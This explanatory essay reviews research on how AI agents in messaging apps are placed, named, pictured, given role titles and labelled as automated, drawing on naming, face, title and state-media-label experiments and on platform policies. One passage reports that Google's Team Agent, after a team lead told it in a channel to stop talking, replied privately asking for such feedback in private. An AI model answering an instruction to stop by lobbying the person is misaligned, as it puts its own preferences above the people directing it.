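A direct message from a colleague usually means the colleague wants something from the recipient in particular, so people pay attention to it. An agent that can send direct messages first gets the same attention. One participant in the Google study was glad that Team Agent had written to them privately when their work drifted from the team's plan. An agent confined to its own tab would have had to wait for them to check it.

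Others objected strongly. "I don't remember anyone on the team saying we accept being DM'd by it," said one. Yet Team Agent let teams set up an allow list, which restricted its direct messages to people who had agreed to receive them. An administrator may have added this participant without asking, or the participant may have agreed and forgotten. Qadri and colleagues conclude that such a safeguard depends on how administrators explain and configure it. A designer could also let recipients refuse further contact from within the first message, although this wouldn't prevent the first message itself.

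The content of the agent's private messages could be as contentious as the fact that it sent them. It messaged one person to object to the tone of a sarcastic joke, which left a teammate "freaked" out. In another team, an engineering lead told the agent in a channel to stop talking. It replied privately that, as a team member, it would prefer to receive such feedback away from the group. The lead shared a screenshot, and a participant impressed by the exchange concluded, "It has a feeling." Like the mother in Liv's group, this participant knew that the sender was an agent.

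Google's developers stopped Team Agent from using anything said in a direct message when it acted in the group. This protected confidences, but one participant compared the agent unfavourably with a good programme manager, who lets private conversations inform what they do in the group without repeating them.

Products also differ in who can stop agents from messaging people. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity*, an organisation's owner can turn off direct messages with Claude for everyone. Pipeline Mag's *Google's AI Teammate Study Warns Against What Ando Just Launched* (2026), an AI-written article, quotes a TechCrunch report that Ando's agents can message people on their own without waiting for approval. An organisation-wide control is simple to apply, but it does not let one person refuse messages while colleagues who find them useful keep receiving them.

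### Experiments on placement

Borges and Gill cite two group studies that bear on placement. In one, Houde and colleagues (2025) built Koala, an agent that joined brainstorming sessions in Slack. Participants preferred working with it but felt overwhelmed by the ideas it contributed unasked. The main lesson for designers is that an agent can contribute too often even when people like working with it. The study provides little evidence about how people respond to an agent after months of getting used to it, because the teams were formed only for the sessions and Koala had no lasting identity.

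Johnson and colleagues (2026) come closer by studying the "social prominence" that an interface gives an agent, which covers its presence in a shared space and users' control over it. According to Borges and Gill's summary, prominence affected whether groups treated the agent as a participant who mattered. One person said, "I felt bad after we ignored her." This supports the idea that an interface can create a sense of obligation, as it may have done in Liv's groups. But prominence combines presence with control, and people could treat the agent as a participant who mattered while knowing what it was.

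Judging by their reported designs, none of these studies varied placement alone and measured whether people could identify the agent. Yan and colleagues measured identification, but every agent in their experiment appeared in a group chat. Borges and Gill propose experiments that would give the same model different combinations of markers. They predict, for example, that a place in the contact list will change people's view of an agent faster than a picture will. Their main outcome would be whether users regard the agent as a tool or an entity. Someone could, as Borges did, move from one view to the other without ever mistaking the agent for a person.

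It is therefore plausible but untested that people more easily mistake an agent for a friend when it appears in an inbox. Designers have a stronger reason to consider who will encounter the agent. In a separate app or a dedicated chat, that is usually the person who set it up, but in a group or an unexpected direct message, it may be someone who has never heard of the agent and cannot tell from the location that it is a machine.

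## Choosing a name, a picture and a role title

When an agent's location does not show that it is software, people usually look next at its name and picture. At work they may also see a role title, such as "assistant" or "teammate". Researchers have tested all of these cues, but mostly to find out whether customers like an agent, and few have asked whether people know it is software.

### Humanlike, trusted or mistaken for human

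A person can find an agent humanlike, trust it, or believe it is human, and none of these implies the others. People trust pocket calculators without finding them humanlike. Borges found Liv humanlike but knew it was software, whereas Wongbandue seems to have believed Big sis Billie was a woman.

Researchers usually measure humanlikeness by asking for ratings, such as on a scale from "machinelike" to "humanlike". They measure trust with questionnaires, or by how much of a stake people hand over to the agent. To measure whether participants believe their partner is human, researchers have to leave them in some doubt and then ask what the partner was. Experiments on names and pictures rarely do this, because researchers normally tell participants at the start that the partner is a chatbot. Yan and colleagues measured this belief in their group chats, but they gave people and agents the same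 kind of name, so their results cannot show how a name affects it.

### Names

An agent can have a personal name such as "Maya", a product name, or a functional name such as "Scheduling bot". A product name helps only readers who know the product, and some product names, such as Claude, are also first names.

*Living up to the chatbot hype* (Araujo, 2018) reports one of the most cited experiments on naming. Its 175 participants had to change the address for a flower delivery by chatting with an online shop's agent. Some used "Emma", which wrote informally and responded to "hello" and "good bye". The rest used "ChatBotX", which wrote formally and responded to "start" and "quit". Neither had a picture, and the instructions described both as virtual agents.

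Participants rated Emma as more humanlike, by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale. They found it more likeable, sociable, friendly and personal, by 1.39 points on a ten-point scale. Emma's users felt a closer emotional connection with the shop but were no more satisfied with it. Araujo did not measure trust in the agent or ask whether anyone thought Emma was a person.

The experiment also varied how the instructions introduced the agent. Some participants read that it ran on artificial intelligence, and others read only that it was a virtual agent. Mentioning AI lowered ratings of how friendly and personal ChatBotX seemed by 1.29 points out of ten, but did not significantly change Emma's ratings. A human name and manner may therefore reduce the effect of telling people that they are dealing with AI. Araujo found that humanlike cues increased social presence, the feeling of being with someone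 who responds, among participants who had read about the AI, but not overall. Borges and Gill cite the experiment as evidence that such cues increase social presence.

Araujo changed the name and the language together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Reani, He and Bao (2026) varied them separately in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*. They asked 1,256 people to consult a simulated financial adviser about investing their savings. The adviser was called "David" or "bot#156", had a photograph of a person or an image of a computer, and communicated in a human or a machine style. The researchers tested all eight combinations and asked participants to rate how humanlike the adviser seemed, out of seven.

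| Cue | Human version | Machine version | Mean rating, human version | Mean rating, machine version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Warm and chatty | Distant and procedural | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 |
| Picture | Photograph of a person | Image of a computer | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 |
| Name | David | bot#156 | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 |

The name made no difference, which suggests that Emma's writing style impressed people in 2018 more than its name did. The overall effect was also smaller. Emma scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation above ChatBotX, but the fully humanlike adviser, which also had a photograph, scored only about a third of a standard deviation above the fully machinelike one. People may have become harder to impress, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

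This null result is useful for channel designers. Participants already knew that they were consulting a chatbot, so the name gave them no new information. In a messaging app, the name often has to identify the sender by itself, because notifications, mentions, quoted replies and search results may have no room for a label. In a notification, "David" looks like a colleague, unlike "bot#156". If a machine name lowers humanlikeness by only a hundredth of a point, a designer gives up very little by using one.

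None of these experiments tested a functional name such as "Scheduling bot", since neither "bot#156" nor "ChatBotX" describes what the agent does. A functional name also shows people what to use the agent for and is easier to remember than a serial number. Its main drawback is that it can become misleading as the agent acquires new duties. If "Scheduling bot" starts drafting budgets, its name still correctly identifies it as a machine but gives people the wrong idea of what it can do. A broader name, such as "Project bot", would stay accurate for longer. A personal name such as "Maya" can cause confusion if a person with the same name joins the team.

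### Pictures

Eun Go and S. Shyam Sundar tested a picture alongside two other cues in *Humanizing chatbots* (2019). According to Penn State's *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown*, their 141 participants used an online store's live chat while imagining they were shopping for a camera for a friend's birthday. A notice introduced the chat partner as either a chatbot or a person, next to either a human avatar or a plain speech bubble. In some versions, the replies repeated part of what the participant had written. A person typed the replies in all eight versions.

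A human avatar led people to expect more, so they were disappointed when the replies were unresponsive. Calling the partner a person also raised expectations. Responsive replies made up for a plain speech bubble. The experiment measured how human the partner seemed and how people reacted to the chat. The published accounts do not report whether participants believed the notice. The experiment was also small for a result that depends on combinations of cues, with about 18 people in each version.

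Current agents are fluent enough that few would disappoint users as the 2019 chat did, but a portrait can still raise other expectations. Liv's portrait, for example, may be one reason Borges's friend expected the agent to react to her baby's photo.

The photograph's effect in Reani and colleagues' experiment was borderline and seems to have depended on the adviser's style. An adviser with a photograph and the name David but a machinelike style scored no higher than the version with no human cues, so adding a photograph to a curt agent may not help.

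A photograph of a real person is a problem because it shows someone who is not writing the messages. A generated face doesn't use anyone's identity, but readers cannot be expected to notice that it is generated. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), 315 people tried to tell generated faces from photographs and were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Other participants rated the generated faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones.

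Five minutes of training helps a little. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray and colleagues found that people with ordinary face-recognition skills identified 31% of generated faces without training and 51% with it. Readers of a chat are unlikely to do even that well, since they see a face the size of a fingernail and have no reason to examine it. Both experiments measured beliefs about the picture, not about the sender. Even a reader who spots a generated face can't conclude that the account belongs to an agent, because people use generated portraits too.

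Cartoons have the same weakness. Plenty of people use a drawing or a pet as their profile picture, and Billie's stylised image did not prevent Wongbandue's mistake. A company logo does not depict an individual, but human staff also answer customers from accounts with logos. The clearest choice is a picture that few people would choose for themselves, such as a robot or a calendar icon. This recommendation is inferred from how people use pictures. The chatbot experiments above compared human images only with a computer, a speech bubble or a robot emoji, and did not measure what participants believed they were talking to.

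### Cues in combination

Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl (2021), in *Texting with Humanlike Conversational Agents*, found that adding humanlike cues does not always make an agent seem more humanlike. They sorted cues into human identity cues, such as a name or gender; verbal cues, such as small talk; and nonverbal cues, such as typing indicators, delays and emoticons. In their online experiment, nonverbal cues made an agent seem less humanlike on their own, but more humanlike when the agent also had verbal or identity cues.

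In a newer and much larger test, the effects of two sets of cues did add up. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. All of them knew it was an AI system. One set of cues gave the chatbot a local first name ("Alex" in English), an emoji of a person instead of a robot, an informal tone and uneven reply times. The other made it express empathy, warmth and an interest in getting to know the user.

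On a five-point scale, the first bundle raised humanlikeness by 0.20, the second by 0.18, and both together by 0.39, almost exactly the sum. Seeger and colleagues tested different combinations, so their results do not conflict with these. Taken together, the results mean that a designer cannot predict the effect of a new combination from the effects of its parts.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust separately, with a game in which participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. The most and least humanlike versions received almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. However, participants sent more messages to the humanlike version, by a quarter of a standard deviation. Reani and colleagues found that none of their eight designs changed trust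 in the financial adviser.

The abstract of Reani and colleagues' paper may give a different impression, since it reports that anthropomorphism increases trust. That finding concerns how humanlike each participant found the adviser, whatever its design. Participants who rated it as more humanlike also reported more trust, with correlations of 0.59 for emotional trust and 0.39 for trust in its competence. But the researchers randomly assigned only the design, so these correlations don't establish that seeming humanlike increased trust. Someone who likes chatbots in general would probably give this one high ratings for both humanlikeness and trust.

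These results make it hard to argue that a name and a face cause misplaced trust in the average user, but some groups may respond differently. The humanlike chatbot increased reported trust in Brazil, while the version with only the first bundle reduced it in Japan. Each country had only about 100 people per version, so the researchers treat these differences as exploratory. They kept to safe topics and did not study people in distress, people with cognitive impairments, or anyone who had not been told that the chatbot was AI.

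### Role titles

A role title suggests who is responsible for the work. People who use a tool, such as a spreadsheet, expect to answer for the result. An employee shares responsibility for their own work, and a manager reviews it. "Assistant" and "teammate" suggest something between a tool and an employee, though both words are also used for people. "Assistant" at least implies that the agent is working on someone's behalf, whereas "teammate" doesn't indicate whose.

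The best-known evidence on titles comes from Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, and staff at the consulting firm BCG. O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article, *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), reported that people caught 18% fewer errors in work from an "AI employee" than in work from a chatbot. BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), gives the same figure and attributes it to a study of more than 1,200 managers. The research paper describes a narrower result than either of these accounts.

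For *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (draft, March 2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 813 then completed an experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The documents were the same for everyone.

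Across all the managers, the title made no difference to accuracy. It mattered only among those whose own companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, which 23% of the managers surveyed had reported. Their accuracy was 16% lower with ALEX-3 than with the AI tool, a drop of 0.07 from an F1 score of 0.44. The F1 score combines the share of errors that a manager caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors. The share of errors caught fell by 7 percentage points from 37%, or about 19%, so the 18% in the press probably refers to a version of this measure. A July version of the paper still gives 16% for this subgroup only, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

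If the same 23% held among the managers who finished, the subgroup had fewer than 200 people, or about 60 in each group. Their firms also tended to be larger and to encourage AI more than those of the other managers. Wiles and colleagues checked whether heavy AI use, firm size or work in the technology industry could produce the same pattern, and none did. Even so, a result from one subgroup of this size needs repeating.

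The descriptions differed in more than the title. ALEX-3 had worked for the manager for six months and appeared on the organisation chart, whereas the manager had only recently started using the tool. Someone might reasonably check a familiar system less. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in the subgroup checked Alex's work no less carefully than the tool's. The problem was therefore specific to the AI employee and did not follow from the word "employee" alone.

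These managers had not mistaken ALEX-3 for a person. When asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, about 89% of all the managers in the ALEX-3 group answered correctly, compared with 76% in the tool group. The title seems to have helped people remember who the author was, while making some of them less careful. It did not make managers more confident in signing off the documents, so greater trust does not obviously explain the drop in care either.

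A shift in responsibility is a better explanation. When managers in the subgroup divided up responsibility for the documents, those with ALEX-3 assigned themselves 9 percentage points less than those with the tool, and assigned the AI system 8 points more. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass recounts one manager's description of how this worked with a real agent called Kevin. When something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake. Nobody can discipline Kevin, so responsibility shifted to the agent effectively disappears.

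Managers in the subgroup were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review, from a baseline of 50%. Wiles described this to HCAMag as "kicking it down the road", which may be too harsh. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting another review when they had caught fewer than half of the errors, as most of the subgroup probably had. By the researchers' measure, requests for review matched actual performance better with ALEX-3 than with the tool. A second reviewer could make up for the first one's carelessness, unless they assume that the first one checked the work.

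Two human resources executives told Wiles at a conference that treating agents as real employees raised productivity and put their companies at the cutting edge, according to The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026). The experiment did not measure productivity in general. It found that the employee title made managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, by 11 percentage points, but did not make them more eager to adopt AI. Almost 90% already wanted to adopt it, which left little room for an increase.

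No experiment here tested "assistant" or "teammate". In Wiles and colleagues' survey, managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee were more optimistic about it, but also worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how the company would use it. These are correlations, and the survey combined "teammate" and "employee". Wiles advises giving every agent a human owner who answers for its mistakes. The profile can show the owner's name beside the title, as in "Drafting tool, owner: Priya", which is more useful to a reader than any of the four titles alone.

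### The case for humanlike design

*Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Roschk and Hosseinpour, 2026), a meta-analysis, reports that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones. Companies hope that humanlike design will narrow the gap. People know how to talk to a person, so they may find a humanlike agent easier to use and to predict. One may also feel like company to someone who lacks it. People also seem to want humanlike agents. In an earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 1,100 people had a short chat with a fairly neutral version of GPT-4o, and 76% said they would prefer something more humanlike.

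*Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 108 samples, covering 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, including chatbots. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether humanlikeness made people more willing to use a robot, less willing, or neither. Blut and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the type of robot and the service it provides. Usefulness and apparent intelligence helped to explain the effect, while there was less support for rapport as an explanation. The argument from warmth is therefore weaker than the argument from ease of use. The meta-analysis measured how humanlike people found a robot, not how its makers had designed it, so it cannot show that adding a name or a face would raise adoption.

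Some of the benefits of a personal name may not depend on seeming human. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) point out that customers also respond better to human employees when names are part of the service. People may appreciate the personal attention, which an agent with a functional name can also give.

The arguments against humanlike design include eeriness and raised expectations. A very humanlike robot can make people uncomfortable, and Blut and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred machinelike robots for investigative work. They also cite research in which chatbots that imitated people often convinced customers that they were talking to a person. This belief is the third outcome, and it matters most in a shared channel, where some readers will have missed the agent's introduction.

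Engagement is also a doubtful benefit in a group. A shop may want customers to send its chatbot more messages, but in a shared channel everyone else has to scroll past the extra messages.

An agent can be both warm and recognisable as a machine, because the two depend partly on different cues. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, communication style did the most to make the agent seem human, and the name had no effect. A team can therefore let its agent write in a friendly way and still give it a machine's name and picture. The friendlier the writing, the more the name and picture matter, because participants in Yan and colleagues' chats took a conversational style as a sign of a person.

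### Redesigning "Maya"

Suppose a charity's events team has a channel with eleven people. The team leader, Priya, adds an agent called Maya, with a portrait of a smiling woman and the title "Operations teammate". It books meetings and drafts a weekly budget summary. Its first message is "Hi all, so happy to be joining you!" Priya has already explained to the others that Maya is software. A month later, a contractor who has not seen that explanation joins the channel and finds twelve names and faces in the member list.

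Priya changes the name first, because it appears in the most places. In the member list, a notification or a quoted message, "Planning bot" would tell the contractor what Maya is. The name also needs to be short, because a phone might cut "Maya, our planning and budget bot" to "Maya, our plan", which leaves out "bot". If the team likes the old name, "Bot Maya" keeps it and would still fit.

Priya next replaces the portrait with a calendar icon, which nobody on the team would use for themselves. A generated face would avoid using a real person's photograph, but the contractor would still think the account belonged to a woman. A cartoon portrait would look like a colleague's profile picture, and the charity's logo already appears on an account that its press officer uses.

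She then replaces "Operations teammate" with "Planning and drafting tool, owner: Priya". If the charity lists the agent on its staff chart, she moves it to a list of the team's software. Wiles and colleagues found that a title alone had no effect in organisations that did not already put agents on their charts, so she has little reason to expect that it would make this team careless. But changing the title is easy, and the contractor can then see whom to ask when a meeting is in the wrong place.

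The role title does not ensure that anyone checks the budget summary, though. Previously, the treasurer assumed Priya had reviewed Maya's summary, and Priya assumed the treasurer would read it closely. Priya now checks each draft against the accounts and tells the treasurer which figures she has checked. If she asks for a second review, the treasurer knows the request is not a formality.

Finally, Priya rewrites the bot's introduction and pins it to the channel: "Planning bot books meetings and drafts the budget summary. Priya checks the summary." The bot can still be polite and thank people for sending their dates, but it no longer writes that it is happy. Some of the team may find it duller and use it less. If that becomes a problem, Priya can make its writing livelier before she considers bringing back the face.

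## Labelling the account as automated

Whoever sets up an agent usually chooses its name and picture, so one agent can be called "Maya" and have a smiling portrait even if the other bots in the channel are sensibly named. An automation label can be more dependable because the platform can put the same mark on every agent's account. Someone still has to choose the label's wording, size and position, and decide who applies it, whether it also appears in notifications and member lists, and whether the operator can switch it off.

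### Wording

Platforms label automated accounts with words such as "bot", "app", "AI" and "automated". "Bot" is short, and few people would call themselves one, but it has a bad reputation. When Twitter described its new label in *The secret world of good bots* (2021), it expected the word to make readers think of spammers and Russian troll farms. The label reads "automated" and came with a robot icon. "Automated" sounds more neutral, but it doesn't distinguish an account that posts earthquake alerts from an agent that can discuss them.

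Discord, a group chat service, changed the label beside its bots' names from "bot" to "app". In the support-site thread *Change "app" back to "bot"*, one user complained that the new label made it less clear what the accounts do and that people were confusing them with the Discord app itself. A few complaints don't show that many people misread the label, but people also send messages through apps, so "app" does not rule out a human sender.

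"AI" is more specific but easy to misread. In many typefaces it looks the same as "Al", short for Albert, and next to a name it could refer to the person's employer or field of work. "AI" was the only label on Big sis Billie's profile that identified the account as automated.

Most research on wording concerns labels on content, such as a picture or an article, rather than on the account that posted it. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs on AI-generated images. The 911 participants each saw eight images, with one of the designs or no label, and rated how likely they were to believe that AI had made or significantly altered each one. Every design raised this belief. The two most effective used the words "Made with AI" and raised it by more than 0.4 standard deviations. The differences between designs were small, and the analysis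 treated each person's eight ratings as if they came from different people, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Participants most trusted a different design, a detailed, neutrally worded note on the image's origin that did not mention AI. A team that asked only which label people trusted might therefore pick one that conveys the main point less effectively.

"AI bot" seems a reasonable label for an account, whereas "Made with AI" would be odd beneath a name. "AI bot" shows that the sender is not a person, distinguishes an agent from a simple alert service, and is short enough for a member list. Gamage and colleagues did not compare labels for senders, so this judgement is based on the meanings of the words, and a designer should test the label on the people who will use the channel.

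### Labels on four platforms

Telegram, Discord, X (formerly Twitter) and Slack differ in how much they leave to the operator.

| Platform | Wording | Where readers see it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | "bot" | In the chat, in place of "last seen"; usually in the username too | Telegram, though owners can avoid the username ending |
| Discord | "app", formerly "bot" | Beside the name, including in the member list | Discord |
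| X | "automated" | On the profile, under the name and handle; sometimes on posts | The account's manager |
| Slack's design guide | No fixed word; the name, picture and description should show that it is AI | Wherever those cues appear | The developer |

Telegram gives bots their own type of account. According to Telegram's *Bots*, the chat displays "bot" where a person's account would show when they were last online. This is a clever place for the label because people may already look there to see whether a friend is around. Bots also can't start conversations, so anyone chatting privately with one must have started the chat themselves.

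Discord also provides a separate account type for bots. It forbids people from automating ordinary accounts and may close those it catches. The MakeUseOf guide to Discord apps, written when the label still read "bot", suggests checking the member list for the label to see which apps are active.

X relies on the account's manager to add the label. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the manager sets the account to display the label and links the account to a human-run one, so that readers can see who is responsible. X's rules require automated accounts to have the label, but the same help page says the label appears once an account accepts an invitation to a test group. If a manager ignores the rule, the bot stays unlabelled until X notices.

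The early volunteers were unlikely to cause trouble. Twitter began with ten developers it already knew, who labelled 532 accounts. About 500 of these were made by one artist, Andrei Taraschuk, whose bots post paintings. He wanted the label so that followers of his Monet bot wouldn't think they were following Monet. Someone whose bot earns money by passing as a person has an incentive not to label it.

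Slack's *Agent design* recommends that developers choose a clearly non-human picture and a name that describes the agent's function, such as "Recruit Assistant" or "Deal Desk". These names are better than a personal name like "Maya", but a recruitment assistant may be a person, and in many companies the deal desk is a team that approves sales contracts. An agent whose developer follows this advice therefore still needs a label showing that the account is automated.

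### Who applies the label

A platform that has a separate account type for bots doesn't have to judge which accounts need a label. This method fails when somebody runs an agent from an ordinary account, which is why Discord's ban on doing so matters.

Labels that depend on a platform's judgement are more fragile. Twitter used to tag news outlets it considered "state-affiliated media". In April 2023 it applied the tag to National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, which then left the platform. Twitter later dropped all its state-media labels. A bot label based on suspicion could be misapplied in the same way, just as researchers using Botometer have counted real people as bots.

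A person and a bot may also take turns using the same account. Since May 2026, every Telegram user has been able to connect a bot to their profile and let it answer messages for them, according to Telegram's *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles*. Chat Data's *Telegram Business Account Support* advertises one such service and lists "no bot label" among its attractions. Messages that a bot sends for a user need their own label instead of a label on the account.

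Linking the label to an owner, as X does, gives readers someone to complain to. Hannah Kolbeck, one of the first developers to use Twitter's label, worried that it could expose the owner of a controversial bot to harassment. The owner's name is usually safe to show to colleagues. On a public platform, a designer could instead name an organisation or let people contact the owner without learning who it is.

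### Where the label goes

A label on a profile page helps only readers who open the profile. Elsewhere, such as in the inbox or a group's member list, readers may see only the account's name.

Facebook's label for state-controlled media shows that a label can be easy to miss. Meta's policy was to show it on an outlet's page and in the feed. The advocacy group Accountable Tech checked the app and found that the label on a page was visible only after opening the "about" section, and that the label in the feed was in small text.

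Telegram bots' usernames normally end in "bot", which partly solves the problem because the label appears wherever the username does. Exceptions include Telegram's own @gif and @bing, and owners can also assign bots "collectible" usernames without the ending. A notification that shows only the display name would still omit the label. A platform could avoid this by adding "(bot)" to the display name, so that every screen that shows the name also shows the label.

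Member lists can omit bots that post in a chat. Telegram's "guest" bots can reply in a chat without joining it, which Telegram presents as a way to avoid cluttering the member list. Similarly, a Discord user can add an app to their own account and use it in any of their servers or direct messages. Discord lists such an app in that user's settings, whereas an app added to a server appears among the server's members. Someone checking the member list would therefore miss these guest bots and personal apps, so the label has to be on their replies.

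Telegram's member list shows whether a bot currently receives all of a group's messages or only some, which most labels leave out. By default, a bot receives only messages that concern it, such as commands and replies to it, but its owner can change this so that it receives everything. The baby photo in Liv's group shows why people might want to know the setting.

### Labels that nobody notices

These choices help only if people notice the label. The best evidence on whether they do comes from labels for state-controlled media, which many platforms have attached to accounts in much the same way as bot labels.

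Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, tested Twitter's version in May 2022. They showed 2,555 American adults 16 tweets, one at a time. Six came from *Global Times*, a Chinese state outlet that few participants had heard of. In three groups, these tweets had a tag in small grey letters under the account name, reading "China state-affiliated media", "Serbia state-affiliated media" or "State-affiliated media". A fourth group saw a larger blue label beneath false tweets, marking them as false information. A fifth saw no labels.

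Participants rated the accuracy of each tweet's main claim from 1 to 4. For the false *Global Times* tweets, the average rating was 1.92 with no label and 1.96 with a state-media tag, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With the fact-check label, the average fell to 1.73.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants which labels they had seen. In the group with the general tag, 25% answered correctly, as did 31% of the group with the Serbian tag, compared with 52% of the fact-check group. Only 15% of the group with the Chinese tag answered correctly, but they had also seen a fact-check label by mistake, which may have confused them.

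Even these figures are generous, because some people guess. In the group that saw no labels, 11% still reported a state-media tag. If people who miss a tag guess at the same rate, the share *p* who really registered the general tag satisfies:

*p* + 0.11 × (1 − *p*) = 0.252

This gives a *p* of about 16%. The same calculation gives 23% for the Serbian tag and 51% for the fact-check label, which only 3% of the unlabelled group reported.

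The participants had passed two attention checks before starting, and 84% could later pick out a tweet they had seen from a list. They were not careless, and seem to have read the tweets but missed the tags. Some may have noticed a tag and forgotten it by the end, but they would still have lost track of the source.

A label that few people notice will have a small average effect, even if it works well on those who do. Betzer and colleagues think this is why the tags failed, but it is probably only part of the explanation. The fact-check label lowered ratings by 0.19 on average. If the change came entirely from the 51% who noticed the label, their ratings fell by about 0.38. If the Serbian tag had affected the 23% who noticed it as strongly, the average rating among everyone shown the tag would have fallen by about 0.09, but the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 0.025. So people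 who noticed the tag probably responded less than those who noticed the fact-check label.

A "false information" tag marks a claim as false, whereas "state-affiliated media" only describes the source and leaves readers to decide what that means for the claim. A third of the participants said they had at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, the Chinese and Serbian tags made this group believe the false tweets slightly more.

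### Noticing on Facebook and YouTube

In June 2020, Facebook began labelling media outlets under their government's editorial control (Facebook, 2020). Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski (2024) studied the effects in *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, using two randomised online experiments and data on real engagement before and after the launch. The labels reduced engagement with a post only if users noticed the label and viewed the country negatively. If people liked the country, as with Canada, a label might increase engagement. Training made more users notice the labels.

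The experiments measured whether people intended to engage with posts, not whether they believed them. The YouTube study by Nassetta and Gross (2020), *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, comes closer to measuring belief. Videos from the Russian broadcaster RT somewhat influenced viewers' opinions, and labels about RT's funding could counteract this, but only when viewers noticed and absorbed them. According to Betzer and colleagues, 51% of viewers who saw the label could identify RT as state-funded, compared with just over 40% of those who saw no label. The labels worked best when the researchers placed them over the video instead of below it.

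Researchers can't randomly assign people to notice a label. People who notice one may be more careful readers in general, who would have hesitated over the post anyway, so these studies may overstate the effect of noticing. The studies still give designers good reason to measure how many people notice a label, and the results on training and position show that a platform can change that number.

### From state media to bots

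Like these tags, a bot label is often a word or two in small type beside or beneath a name. There is little reason to expect a grey "bot" label to attract much more attention than a grey "state-affiliated media" label. People scrolling through a real feed would probably notice fewer tags than Betzer's participants, who saw one tweet at a time and were told to read it.

People could find a label easier to notice in a chat than in a feed, because the name at the top may stay in view while the messages scroll. They also return to the same correspondent for weeks. Seeing the label repeatedly might help them notice it or lead them to ignore it, and a single session with 16 tweets cannot show which.

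The results on belief and sharing apply less well to bot labels, because a bot label has a different purpose. It succeeds if the reader knows that software sent the message, even if they then believe the message and share it. A bot label might also either raise or lower engagement. On Facebook, the effect depended on what people thought of the country, so for a bot label it may depend on what they think of bots.

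### Experiments with labelled bots

In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that a bot label could make people more willing to engage. They tracked the eye movements of 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China, and analysed questionnaires from 54 of them. Each pupil looked at six social media posts with a bot's reply, which tested labels on accounts, and six news posts with an AI-generated image, which tested labels on content.

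One group saw no labels. Another saw a simple label, "AI social bots", after the bot's username. A third saw the same label and could hover over it to read that a large language model produced the replies. The simple label increased trust in the bot and willingness to interact with it. The label with the explanation did not clearly increase either compared with no label, and it led to lower trust in the platform than the simple label did.

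For the news images, the simple label reduced trust, while a longer, cautionary one made pupils less willing to share the post. The same pupils responded differently to disclosure depending on whether it described a chatbot or a piece of news.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the simple label drew attention to the bot, but their figures are mixed. Pupils who saw it looked more at the bot's account details, relative to the space these took up. But they spent less time on the bot material overall than pupils who saw no label (1.35 seconds against 1.70), and the group with the detailed label spent only 1.17 seconds. Perhaps people move on sooner when they can see from a label who is writing.

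The study is too small to settle much, with fewer than 20 questionnaires per group on average. The pupils also judged replies to other people without chatting to the bot themselves. Trust in AI is unusually high in China, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 87% of the Chinese public trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. A label that reassures pupils in Henan might therefore put off American readers. The hover box also would not work on most phones, which have no pointer.

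*Social Bot Identity Disclosure and User Engagement* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studied the introduction of Twitter's automated label, so its evidence also concerns accounts. It used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in engagement with labelled accounts after the label appeared and subtracts the change over the same period among comparable accounts without it. The result estimates the label's effect, provided that the two sets of accounts would have followed the same trend without the label.

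People commented less on labelled bots' posts, but did not like or retweet them less. The pattern was stronger for more influential bots. If Twitter had been showing labelled accounts to fewer people, likes and retweets should have fallen too, so the drop in comments probably came from readers reacting to the label. The main weakness is that the first owners to label their bots volunteered, and an owner who decides to label a bot may change its posts at the same time.

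Fewer comments are not necessarily a loss. Kolbeck's bot reminds users to add descriptions to their pictures, and before the label, people wrote to ask how it could reply to every post and whether it had a life. A label would have made these questions unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues' results cannot show how many of the missing comments were questions like these and how many were useful replies.

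### Lost sales and cooperation

In a 2019 experiment, Luo and colleagues found that telling customers early on that they were dealing with a chatbot sharply cut sales. In another experiment that year, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people cooperated less with a bot when they knew it was a bot. Both studies predate today's agents, and people have since had years to get used to chatbots.

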